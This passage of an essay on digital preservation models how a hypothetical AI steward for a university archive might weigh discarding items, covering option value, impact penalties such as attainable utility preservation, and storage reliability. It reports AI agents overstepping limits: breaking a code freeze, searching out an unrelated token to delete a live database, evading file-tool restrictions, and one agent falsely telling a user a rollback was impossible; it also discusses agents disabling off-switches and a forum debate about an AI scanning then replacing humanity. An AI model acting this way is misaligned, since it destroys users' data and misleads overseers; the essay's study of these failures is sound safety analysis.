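At the end of the year, somebody could make the same argument for keeping the item another year. A steward that accepted it every time would never throw anything away.

By this calculation, the agent should still discard some things. If the chance that the item will prove valuable is 5% instead of 10%, waiting scores −1 + 0.05 × 14 = −0.3, so the agent should discard it at once. The break-even chance is 1 in 14, or about 7%. Traeger's general rule is to act irreversibly now only if the immediate gain exceeds the full value of being able to decide later.

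Waiting is also pointless if the agent will learn nothing. In the original example, an agent that knows no more after a year will score −0.5 by keeping the item, because its best plan in the second year is to pay again, still without knowing the item's worth. If q is the chance that it learns the item's worth during the first year, waiting scores −0.5 + 0.9q, which is positive only if q is above about 56%. For the letters, a year is probably too short, since nobody knows when someone will decipher the script. The agent should consider a longer period and include the full cost of storage over that time.

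If nobody finds a use for something in a year, that is weak evidence that it isn't valuable. Suppose an item has a 10% chance of being valuable and, if it is, people have a 50% chance each year of noticing. After two years in which nobody notices, the chance that it is valuable has fallen to under 3%. But if people have only a 2% chance each year of noticing, it is still above 8% after ten years. The value of the Venera photographs was similarly slow to be noticed, so an archive that throws out whatever nobody has asked for in a decade would have thrown them out.

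Budgets limit the argument further. When the disks are full, keeping one item means giving up another, so the real cost of storage is higher than the bill. If that cost rises from 1 to 1.5 a year, waiting in the original example scores −1.5 + 0.1 × 13.5 = −0.15, and the agent should let the item go. Suppose the agent can fill ten units of space with either one video collection, for which waiting is worth 2, or ten small datasets, for which waiting is worth 0.4 each. It should keep the datasets, because waiting is worth 4 for them in total. Under a budget, the argument therefore gives an order for discarding items rather than a ban on discarding them.

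Spending money can be irreversible too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, points out that people who delay sometimes miss an opportunity. If the university spends this year's budget on storing everything, it may have nothing left to pay for interviews with the people who installed the sensors. Those people may die before the university learns which readings matter.

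The agent can often find a cheaper way to store an item while it waits, which is usually better than arguing about whether to wait. If it can keep the item on offline tape for 0.1 a year, the break-even chance falls from 7% to under 1%.

### Choosing without probabilities

The other difficulty is that the calculation needs a probability, and a steward that cannot judge worth may not know whether that probability is 10% or 0.1%.

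The maximin rule uses no probabilities and selects the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Discarding an item scores 0 whatever it turns out to be worth, while waiting scores −1 if it is worthless, so an agent following maximin discards the item, along with everything else that costs money to store. But if the agent counts the destruction of a valuable item as a loss of 15 instead of as a missed gain, discarding has the worst possible outcome, and the agent keeps the item. A steward should not use a rule whose choice depends on which way it counts the same outcome.

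Minimax regret avoids this problem by comparing each plan with the plan that would have been best in hindsight. If the item is worthless, discarding it at once would have been best, so waiting has a regret of 1 and committing to both years has a regret of 2. If the item is valuable, waiting and committing both score 13 and have no regret, while discarding it has a regret of 13. Waiting therefore has the smallest maximum regret, and the rule selects it however the agent does its accounting.

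This supports the cautious steward, but perhaps too strongly. With these storage costs, minimax regret favours waiting whenever an item might be worth more than 3, however unlikely that is, and almost any item might be. Somebody still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously, which is close to estimating their probabilities.

The agent usually needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 7%. If a linguist says a bundle has a 10% to 40% chance of being important, the agent can keep it without asking her to be more precise. If her range is 2% to 20%, the agent can look for cheaper storage or ask the university how cautious it wants to be. The OECD also notes that waiting may reveal the probabilities themselves.

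### Attainable utility preservation

AI researchers have approached the same problem differently. They wanted an agent to avoid serious damage while pursuing its goal, without their having to list everything it might damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent its ordinary task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it is not supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of these goals, compared with doing nothing:

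Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where s is the present situation, a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from then on. The agent subtracts the penalty from its ordinary reward R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ sets how severe the penalty is, and Scale(s) is the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

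Suppose the university's agent earns 0.5 for clearing a shelf and has three auxiliary goals: counting the signs in the letters, sorting the letters by weight, and keeping the shelf empty. It could score 10, 8 and 6 on these goals if it does nothing, or 0, 0 and 9 if it shreds the letters. The penalty is 10 + 8 + 3 = 21, the scale is 24, and with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 21/24 = 0.59. Shredding therefore scores −0.09, so the agent leaves the letters alone. Moving them carefully to another room would hardly change what the agent could do with them, so it would lose almost nothing.

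None of these three goals specifies that letters are precious, and the auxiliary goals in the experiments were even less informative. Turner and colleagues generated them by assigning a random number to every possible situation. The idea is that a destructive act interferes with many goals at once, so it will probably interfere with the right one too, even if nobody knows what that is.

They tested this in five small grid worlds, each with one trap. An agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or block a pallet unrelated to its task. The agents normally used 30 auxiliary goals, although five were enough in the crate world. The results below include versions of AUP with one feature changed, and relative reachability, a method Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018.

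| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

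The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and could plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, and looked only one step ahead when calculating the penalty, disabled its off-switch. When the penalty was severe, with λ above 1, the learning agent never reached its goal.

Relative reachability penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that it could have reached if it had done nothing. It does not penalise the agent for gaining abilities, so it failed the off-switch test, in which an agent that avoids being shut down can reach more situations than one that is off. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so it penalises avoiding shutdown. Relative reachability is also hard to compute, because it requires a calculation for every pair of situations. Ten files, each either kept or deleted, have 1,024 possible situations and over a million pairs.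 AUP needs only one estimate for each auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their way of measuring change and their standard of comparison.

Results from a grid with a few dozen situations are weak evidence about larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore tests AUP in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds with billions of possible situations. Patterns of coloured cells grow and die by simple rules, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers also measured the damage to green patterns, without telling the agent.

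This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from what the agent saw while it wandered at random. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, it caused 28% as much damage on the easiest building task, 63% on a harder one with more green cells, and about 75% on the task of removing red cells. On the most chaotic task it caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward, but on the harder building task it earned less reward. A cruder agent, penalised for every cell that differed from the start, did less damage on some of the calm tasks but usually earned no reward on the chaotic one.

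These results are encouraging for an agent that must avoid wrecking an archive while doing some other job, but they help less with a steward's choice of what to discard. If the agent deletes the only copy of one of its ten files, it halves the number of situations it can reach, whether the file is a unique letter or a blank page. Randomly chosen goals will not usually favour the letter either. The penalty also depends on what the agent's world model can distinguish. If the model treats two signs with different hooks as the same sign, the agent incurs no penalty for merging them.

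### When doing nothing is destructive

An impact penalty measures an agent's effects against a baseline. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In the vase test, this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own rescue. The agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase is a lasting departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

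AUP normally uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Neither baseline suits a steward, because much of what a steward keeps will decay without care. Paper grows mouldy, disks fail, and people who understand a dataset retire. Suppose the roof above the letters will leak tonight and ruin them unless somebody moves them. If the agent does nothing, it could later score 0, 0 and 6 on the three auxiliary goals, since the ruined letters would still take up the shelf. If it moves them to a dry room and brings them back tomorrow, it could score 10, 8 and 6, and the penalty is 0.67 × 18/6 = 2.0. If it shreds them instead, it could score 0, 0 and 9, and the penalty is only 0.67 × 3/6 = 0.3.

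The agent would thus lose more by saving the letters than by shredding them. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it would not penalise the rescue, but it would not penalise letting the letters rot either. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under any baseline of this kind.

Comparing the collection with its starting state works better for the letters, since mould and missing pages would then count against the agent. Researchers usually avoid this baseline because it penalises natural change, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In the pallet test, it made the agent interfere with something already happening. But preserving an archive of finished documents mostly means resisting natural change. The baseline would be bad for the server, because the agent might stop the payroll staff from updating their records.

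For most of the collection, the university could use the work of a competent caretaker as the baseline. It would list the caretaker's tasks, such as repairing leaks, replacing old disks and testing that files still open. The agent would count any loss the caretaker would have prevented as its own doing, even if it never touched the object. The baseline depends on human judgement, because somebody has to write the list and decide how much care the university can afford. But people can judge whether a roof needs mending without knowing what the letters stored under it say.

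### Scanning the world and then destroying it

Some people have hoped that uncertainty about value would make even a very powerful AI careful. The opening comment of *The value of preserving reality*, a forum discussion that began as a comment on an October 2010 blog post, describes an agent that learns how valuable a situation is only by reaching it. Such an agent should not change its environment hastily, in case it destroys something better than anything it has found so far. In particular, it would not replace complex things like humans with simple things like computer chips before analysing what it was replacing.

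Another participant replied that the AI could survey the human race atom by atom and then replace it. The defender of the argument answered that this would freeze humanity if the AI kept all the information, but kill it if the AI computed some statistics and discarded the rest. The critic objected that an AI that never intends to bring people back has in practice killed them either way. A third participant did not want to be analysed, "especially not destructively".

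Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar appeal in an open letter to future AIs, which revises an earlier letter by James Miller and others. He argues that an AI that expects to learn a lot should keep humanity, because it may discover reasons to want it. He concedes that an AI might destroy life on Earth and restore it later, but argues that this could take more resources than leaving it alone, and that the restored humans would be less likely to trust the AI.

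The argument applies only to an agent that is unsure what it values. An agent certain that it wants only computer chips has no reason to expect that waiting will change its mind. Even an uncertain agent has reason to keep only what it might later want, which may be much less than people would ask it to keep. An agent that cared about people's own interests would not treat scanning them as a substitute for keeping them alive, but its reason would be that concern, not its uncertainty.

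Archives commonly save space by scanning papers and throwing them away. Suppose the agent has good scans of a bundle and thinks there is only a 1% chance that the paper will prove worth an additional 15. At 1 unit a year, keeping the paper scores −1 + 0.01 × 14 = −0.86, so the agent should discard it. The calculation is correct, but the 1% is an estimate of how much the scans have missed. The agent could easily be overconfident, since whatever it failed to record is also missing from the evidence it would use to check that estimate.

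### Recoverable deletion and trial shutdown

The simplest way to make destruction less dangerous is to delay it. With soft deletion, a storage system hides an object from users but keeps its data for a fixed period, during which anyone with permission can restore it.

The period has to be long enough for somebody to notice the mistake and finish repairing it. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that its system restores about 10 million objects an hour, so a billion objects would take around four days. If the university's agent deleted a billion files under a 48-hour limit, fewer than half could be restored in time, even if someone started immediately. A 48-hour period that starts on a Friday evening also ends before most staff return to work.

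The agent should therefore make the waiting period long enough for the slowest user it can think of to notice that a file is missing. A month might do for payroll files, but a file that somebody uses for the annual accounts needs more than a year. The protection should also cover overwriting, because an agent can destroy a document by saving an empty file under the same name. The university still pays for the space during the wait, though the agent can move hidden files to cheaper storage. No practical waiting period would help much with the letters, because nobody can read them and so nobody is likely to miss them.

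A running system allows a different test. System administrators who cannot find out what an old server does sometimes switch it off and wait to see who complains, which they call a scream test. In the first example, switching the university's server off for good had an expected utility of −4.05, because there was a 5% chance that the payroll would fail, with a utility of −100. Suppose a failure during a trial shutdown has a utility of only −2, since the payroll clerk would telephone within the hour and the agent would turn the server back on. The trial then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85.

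This assumes that somebody will complain in time. If there is a 10% chance that a failure goes unnoticed until it has caused the full loss of 100, the score falls to 0.36, and if the chance is above about 17%, the trial is worse than leaving the server on. A job that runs once a year may fail silently, and so may an alarm meant only for emergencies. Before the trial, the agent should look for such jobs, warn everyone it can reach, and get the university's permission.

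The agent should also start by disconnecting the server from the network instead of cutting the power, because an old machine that has run for years may not start again. The agent can reconnect a network cable in seconds. Once the server has gone unused for a year, the agent can turn it off, keeping a tested copy of the disk.

Even a successful trial gives the agent information only about people who use the server now, not about a historian of computing who might want to study it in 2090.

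### Data destroyed by AI agents

These precautions would have helped in two recent cases. In July 2025 the founder of the business community SaaStr was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred all changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, although Replit's rollback function restored the data. In February 2026 a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club, an online data community, relied on an out-of-date record of the infrastructure when it ran a command to remove some of it. The command deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes both cases.

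The best documented case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment and ran into a problem with a password or similar credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and looked for an access token that would let it. It found one in an unrelated file and deleted the live database in nine seconds.

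The token had been created to manage web addresses, but it also worked for deleting databases. The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes some of this. Crane says that every token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make it obvious which to choose. They agree on the main gap, which was that Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but a program that sent the same request directly deleted it immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April and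 asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), where a Railway employee replied that deletions by direct request were immediate and permanent.

Railway recovered the PocketOS data from separate disaster backups. It announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now also applies to direct requests. If the delay had applied to them a week earlier, Crane could have restored the volume himself, since he noticed the loss within minutes.

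The agent also had written instructions not to take destructive actions without permission. When Crane asked what had happened, it listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is poor evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. The answer does show that the rules were available to the agent and were not enough to stop it. Designers still write such rules. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives sample instructions to consider "the reversibility and blast radius of actions" and to ask before deleting files.

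Agents can also lose instructions they were given. In another case from 2026, an agent called OpenClaw was supposed to ask the safety director of Meta's superintelligence laboratory before deleting her e-mails, but it deleted them without asking. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that she thought the agent had lost this instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space.

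More capable models have made similar mistakes. In July, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. It is not always clear whether an agent was responsible. In October, anonymous sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage.

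*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the reports that stated whether the user could recover, 40% involved harm that was at least partly permanent. Overwriting and other writes (44%) were slightly more common than deletion (39%). Some causes were trivial. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the directory.

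People rarely post about an agent that tidied their files correctly, so these figures are more useful for understanding why safeguards fail than for estimating how often agents destroy data. In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction on its file tools by running a command instead. Filters that block particular commands work poorly because there are so many ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see what their commands had done noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the changes looked intentional to the agent, but the user could still reject them.

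Researchers have also begun to measure destructive behaviour under controlled conditions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts deleting unrelated files as unintended harm if a careful agent could have done the task without deleting them. ROGUE-AI Bench recreates real incidents. Kaya and colleagues mention another benchmark, SABER, in which every model tested took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases, and small and large models differed little.

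Kaya and colleagues gave six small AI models ordinary database jobs with hidden dangers, in 9,468 trials across nine kinds of database. With default settings, 3% to 17% of trials ended in permanent loss, depending on the model. The rate varied about as much between databases, from 15% on two to zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. These rates may not apply to the best available models, which are much stronger, but the snapshot would work the same way whichever model made the mistake.

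In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the only thing lost was a backup copy of a table of orders. In one task, the agent had a list of the tables the application used and instructions to remove anything else. The backup was not on the list, so an agent that deleted it was following its instructions, at least literally. A steward with a fixed list of what is valuable would make the same mistake.

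Limiting the agents' permissions stopped them from removing whole tables on most of the databases, but they could usually still delete individual rows, because many ordinary jobs require deleting rows. At least a fifth of the damaging trials also ended without a usable report from the agent, mostly because it had run out of turns.

Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, something the agent could not reach saved the data. The university can arrange this deliberately. Its agent could be allowed to mark files for deletion, while a separate system, whose passwords the agent does not have, keeps a log and erases the files only after the waiting period. The agent could still make every mistake described above, and some might never be noticed, but people would have time to notice others before the files were erased.

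## Guarding against damage that nobody notices

Crane knew within minutes that an AI agent had deleted his company's database, but for most items in the university's collection, nobody would notice a loss for years. If a disk corrupts a scanned letter in 2031, a historian who asks for it in 2090 may be the first to find out.

The methods for protecting stored bits require almost no opinion about worth, which seems to set them apart from the rest of a steward's job. The agent makes copies, checks them and replaces the bad ones in the same way for a masterpiece and a blank page. But copies and checks cost money, and the agent has to decide which objects get them.

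### Latent and correlated faults

A latent fault is damage that happens long before anyone detects it. Baker and colleagues contrast it with a visible fault, such as a disk that stops working, which somebody can start to repair at once. Part of a disk can become unreadable without anyone noticing until they next try to read that part. A disk can also write new data in the wrong place, which leaves a file that opens normally but contains the wrong information.

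Some latent faults leave every bit intact. An archive may have lost the key to an encrypted file, or the last machine that reads a certain kind of tape may have broken. The missing units for the university's sensor readings are another example, which nobody noticed until somebody tried to use the readings. Archives are especially exposed to latent faults because opening a file is also a way of checking it, and hardly anyone opens the average archived file.

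Faults are correlated when one makes another more likely or when several have the same cause. Researchers at Berkeley logged every fault among 368 disks for six months, and a single power cut accounted for 22% of machine restarts. The attack in New York on 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre, and its work switched to a second site across the river, as planned. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the second site, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

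### Two copies, with and without checks

Baker and colleagues model an object with two copies. The object is gone if the second copy fails before somebody has repaired the first. After a visible fault, this dangerous period lasts only as long as the repair. After a latent fault, it also includes all the time before anyone notices. The mean time to data loss (MTTDL) is

MTTDL = α × ML² × MV² / [(MV + ML) × (MRV × ML + (MRL + MDL) × MV)]

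where MV and ML are the mean times to a visible and a latent fault, MRV and MRL are the mean times to repair them, and MDL is the mean time to detect a latent fault. The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently, and smaller if a fault in one copy makes a fault in the other more likely.

In their example, a disk has a visible fault every 1.4 million hours (160 years) on average and a latent fault five times as often, or every 32 years. A repair takes 20 minutes. If nobody ever checks the copies, the first latent fault will almost certainly still be there when the other copy fails, so they put the mean time to data loss at 32 years. The chance of losing the data within 50 years is then 79%, or 1 − e^(−50/32).

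If somebody checks both copies three times a year, a latent fault goes undetected for 1,460 hours on average, half the time between checks. Baker and colleagues use a shorter formula here, ML²/(MRL + MDL), which leaves out visible faults. It gives a mean time to data loss of about 6,100 years and a 0.8% chance of loss within 50 years. (The full formula gives about 5,100 years and 1.0%.) Regular checks therefore cut the risk to roughly a hundredth with the same two disks.

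Buying better disks did much less. At 2005 prices, a disk made for businesses cost about 14 times as much per byte as a consumer disk, but over five years of light use it would suffer about six unrecoverable bit errors instead of eight.

Checking wears out the disks, and a faulty repair program can introduce new damage that nobody sees. Checking is also hard to do on the offline tape that would let the agent store doubtful items cheaply, because somebody has to fetch, load and return each tape, and any of these steps can damage it. But an agent's mistaken command cannot erase a tape on a shelf, so the university could keep the copies it checks often on disks and one more on tape.

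### Copies that fail together

If the two copies are somewhat correlated, with α at 0.1, the chance of loss within 50 years rises from 0.8% to 7.8% even with regular checks. Baker and colleagues also give a rough formula for r copies, which assumes that somebody detects every fault at once:

MTTDL = MV × (α × MV / MRV)^(r−1)

With the disks in the example, each extra copy multiplies the expected time to loss by about 4.2 million if the copies fail independently, but by only about 10 at the strongest correlation considered.

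Adding copies cannot reduce the chance of losing an object below the chance that a single event destroys them all. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing independently, and there is also a 2% chance that one event, such as an unpaid bill, wipes out every copy. The chance of losing the object is 11.8% with one copy, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three and still 2% with a hundred.

People are often the danger that all the copies share. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, cites a report that staff mistakes caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over more than 20 years. The British Library designed its digital archive so that no single administrator could affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues think this probably works better than having two administrators approve each dangerous action, because in a crisis both may make the same wrong assumption.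 The university's agent would also be a shared danger if it had the passwords to every copy. Having a second instance of the same AI model approve its actions would be a weak safeguard, since the two instances would probably share more assumptions than two administrators do.

### What a checksum can show

The usual way to look for changed bits is a fixity check. When a file arrives, the agent calculates and stores a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file. Later it repeats the calculation and compares the results. Adding up the sensor readings would give a crude checksum, which would catch a 47 that had turned into a 41 but not two readings that had changed places. Archives use functions that give a different result after almost any accidental change.

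A stored checksum can also be corrupted, so if it differs from a newly computed one, either the file or the stored checksum may have changed. Even if they match, somebody may have altered the file and replaced the stored checksum to fit. The agent should therefore keep its checksums where anyone or any program able to change the files cannot reach them.

When another company stores the files, asking it for their checksums does not prove that it still has them. Rosenthal points out in a later article, *Keeping Bits Safe*, that a broken or dishonest service could save the old checksums and return them after losing the data. The agent can instead choose a random number and ask for the checksum of that number followed by the file. The service cannot know the number in advance, so it needs the file to answer. The agent then compares the answer with one computed from its own copy. If it will not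 keep a copy, it can prepare a supply of random numbers and the matching checksums before it hands the file over.

Checking a large collection is a lot of work. To read a petabyte three times a year, the agent has to read about 95 megabytes every second, which would take up about three-quarters of a gigabit network connection.

A matching checksum shows only that a file's bits are the same as when the agent first calculated the checksum. It will still match if the scanner cut off the bottom line of a letter, or if no program can open the file. To find such faults, people have to try using the files, and they can usually try only a sample. If 1% of the files are unusable, opening 300 at random has a 95% chance of turning up at least one. But if only ten files in ten million are unusable, a sample that size will almost certainly miss them all.

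Fixity checks don't suit the old server while it is running, because its payroll records are supposed to change every month. A checksum that still matched after a month would suggest a problem.

### Comparing copies between libraries

A checksum can reveal that a file has changed, but the agent needs another copy to recover what the file used to contain. If it has two copies that differ and no reliable checksum, it cannot tell which one to trust. With more copies, it can see which version most of them share.

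LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) applies this idea across institutions. *Talk at FAST BoF* (Rosenthal, 2014) describes it as a program at the Stanford University Libraries. It relies on many loosely connected copies on cheap hardware, and audits them instead of waiting for a reader to find the damage. If seven libraries hold the same journal article, and six copies match while the seventh differs, the seventh library can replace its copy with one of the others. The random-number question works here too, because each library has to read its copy to answer.

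Independent libraries have different buildings, budgets and staff, so they avoid many shared dangers. But they may run the same software, and a bug in it could damage most of the copies in the same way. Matching copies also don't prove that the original was intact, since all seven would match if the publisher sent every library an article with a missing page. Before a library overwrites a copy that differs from the rest, it should save that copy for a while in case the majority is wrong.

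It is hard to say how many copies are enough. Rosenthal cites a preliminary study of printed journals that estimated how many copies would reduce the chance of losing them all within a century to between one in a thousand and one in a million. The answer ranged from 3 to 31, depending on the target and on how often individual copies disappear.

Many libraries want the same journals, so each has its own reason to keep a copy. Nobody else has the university's letters. To protect them the same way, the university would have to persuade other libraries to give up space for copies of pages that nobody can read.

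### Why nobody can verify a century of storage in advance

Suppose the university wants an even chance that every bit of its petabyte will survive for a century. Rosenthal treats bits like radioactive atoms, each with the same small chance of flipping in any year. The bit half-life H is the time after which a bit has a 50% chance of having flipped. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and the chance that all of them last 100 years is

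(½)^(100 × 8 × 10¹⁵ / H)

This equals one half when the exponent is 1, so H has to be 8 × 10¹⁷ years, or about 60 million times the age of the universe.

A buyer may want to test a system before trusting it to keep data for a century. Rosenthal imagines filling a thousand systems with a petabyte each, waiting a year and reading everything back. If the design were just good enough, the test would find about five flipped bits among 8 billion billion. The count could be two or nine by chance, so the buyer would need an even larger test to be reasonably sure the design was good enough. The program that compares the bits would also have to make less than one mistake in 10¹⁹ comparisons. *Keeping Bits Safe* estimates that even the thousand-system test would cost ten times as much as the system the buyer wants.

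Moving the data to new equipment every five years does not relax the requirement, because the same number of bits still has to survive for the same number of years, and each move can introduce errors. The real problem is harder, because it also includes fires, bugs, staff mistakes and sabotage, which no laboratory test can reproduce.

One flipped bit in an uncompressed scan changes the shade of a single dot, which no reader will notice, but in a compressed file it can garble much of the page. How much damage the university can accept therefore depends on which properties of the object matter, and the agent cannot learn that from the bits.

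The agent can still notice damage as it happens and repair it, which is more realistic than proving beforehand that the system is good enough.

### What people have measured

Rosenthal describes two studies, from 2007 and 2008, that measured how often large storage systems silently changed data. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a program wrote about 97 petabytes to a range of storage systems and checked them over six months. About 192 million bytes were wrong when read back, and roughly two-thirds of these were still wrong on a second reading. At that rate, about 1.2 megabytes of the university's petabyte would be permanently damaged every six months. Rosenthal calculated that systems would have to become at least a billion times more reliable to meet the standard of keeping a petabyte for a century.

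The other study covered 1.5 million disks in systems made by NetApp. These systems checked themselves and stored extra data for repairs, but in 41 months the disks had more than 400,000 incidents of silent corruption. Over 30,000 of these went undetected until the system was rebuilding data after another failure, when the good copy it needed might already have been lost.

Both studies are nearly twenty years old, and storage has changed a great deal since. The storage company Backblaze publishes current figures for visible faults, and reports that 1.36% of its disks failed in 2025 (Backblaze, 2026). *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) gives an annual failure rate of 1.73% for 354,415 disks between April and June 2026. The rate was 0.55% for the most common model, a 22-terabyte disk averaging about a year and a half old, and 7.63% for a 12-terabyte model averaging seven years old. Age does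 not fully explain the difference, because one model more than nine years old had a rate of 2.46%.

The disk in Baker and colleagues' example fails at only about 0.6% a year. If latent faults are still five times as common as visible ones, which is a large assumption, Doyle's average would raise the 50-year chance of loss for two independent copies from 0.8% to about 6%. Checking monthly instead of three times a year would lower it to about 1.5%.

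### Why the mean time to data loss misleads

A long mean time to data loss, such as the 6,100 years in the example above, does not rule out early loss. Sun Microsystems claimed a mean of 2.4 million years for one of its products. Rosenthal points out that ten systems would have this average if three lost data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. A buyer of one of these systems would then have a 30% chance of losing data in the first year.

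Greenan, Plank and Wylie argue in *Mean time to meaningless* that mean time to data loss is an average over an endless future, while a buyer wants to know about the next ten years. The usual models also assume that replacing a broken disk makes all the others as good as new.

Mean time to data loss also doesn't measure how much data is lost. Suppose one system loses its whole petabyte once in a million years on average, and another loses a kilobyte once in a thousand years. The first system's mean time to data loss is a thousand times longer, but it loses an average of a billion bytes a year, while the second loses one.

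Greenan and colleagues propose measuring the expected number of bytes lost per usable terabyte over a stated period. For a simple set of eight disks, they calculated 14.41 bytes in ten years, which is much easier to interpret than the same system's mean time to data loss of 37.6 years. They also calculated its bit half-life, 26 years, and considered that essentially meaningless too.

Their measure still leaves out things a steward needs to know. An average loss of 14 bytes could mean losing about that much every time, or a one in 70 billion chance of losing the entire terabyte. The measure also counts every byte equally, whether it comes from the only copy of a letter or the third copy of a staff newsletter.

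### Ninety survivors or fifty

Extra copies have become more expensive. In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) reports paying $249.99 for a 20-terabyte disk in November 2024 and finding the same product on sale for $549.99 two years later. At those prices, the disks for one copy of the university's petabyte would have cost about $12,500 in 2024 and $27,500 in 2026. In *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, Shanklin (2026) blames demand from AI data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Internet archival sites struggling to preserve the internet*, some large disks now cost up to three times as much as before. The Internet Archive, which adds about 100 terabytes a day, is struggling to find disks in the sizes it needs.

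Archivists used to count on the cost of storage falling every year. If it falls by 30% a year, keeping something forever costs 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, or about 3.3 times the first year's bill. If it falls by 10% a year, the total is ten times that bill. If it does not fall at all, no fixed sum is enough unless the money earns interest. An archive that commits to an extra copy is therefore betting on future prices, and it may lose the whole collection if it runs out of money.

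Suppose the agent has room for 100 copies, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. If it keeps one copy each of 100 objects, it can expect 90 objects to survive. If it keeps two copies each of 50 objects, each object has a 1% chance of losing both copies, so the agent can expect 49.5 objects to survive, and even perfect protection could not save more than 50.

Rosenthal argues in *Internet Archive's Storage* (2026) that beyond some point, less data survives if the Internet Archive spends more on preventing loss, because it then has less to spend on collecting. A page missing from the Archive is far more likely never to have been collected than to have been lost afterwards, and each further reduction in the risk of loss costs more than the last. He does not recommend keeping only one copy, and the Archive stores its data on more than one machine.

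A second copy helps only if the first one fails and the second does not. If each copy has a 10% chance of failing, a second copy of an object worth w adds an expected value of 0.1 × 0.9 × w. Using the space for a new object worth v adds 0.9 × v, so the second copy is better only if w is more than ten times v. In general, if each copy has a chance p of failing, the copied object has to be worth more than 1/p times the one it displaces. On safer storage, where p is 1%, it has to be worth more than a hundred times as much.

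A steward that keeps as many objects as it can, because it has no reason to think that one matters more than another, is still judging their worth by treating them as equal. To count the objects that survive, it also has to decide what counts as one object, since the letters could be 40,000 objects or a single collection.

Keeping two copies of 50 objects is sometimes the better choice even if all the objects are worth the same. The university may have promised 50 depositors to keep what they brought. With one copy of each object, it has a 0.5% chance of keeping every promise, and with two copies it has a 61% chance. The 50 other people it turned away may be disappointed, but it has not broken a promise to them.

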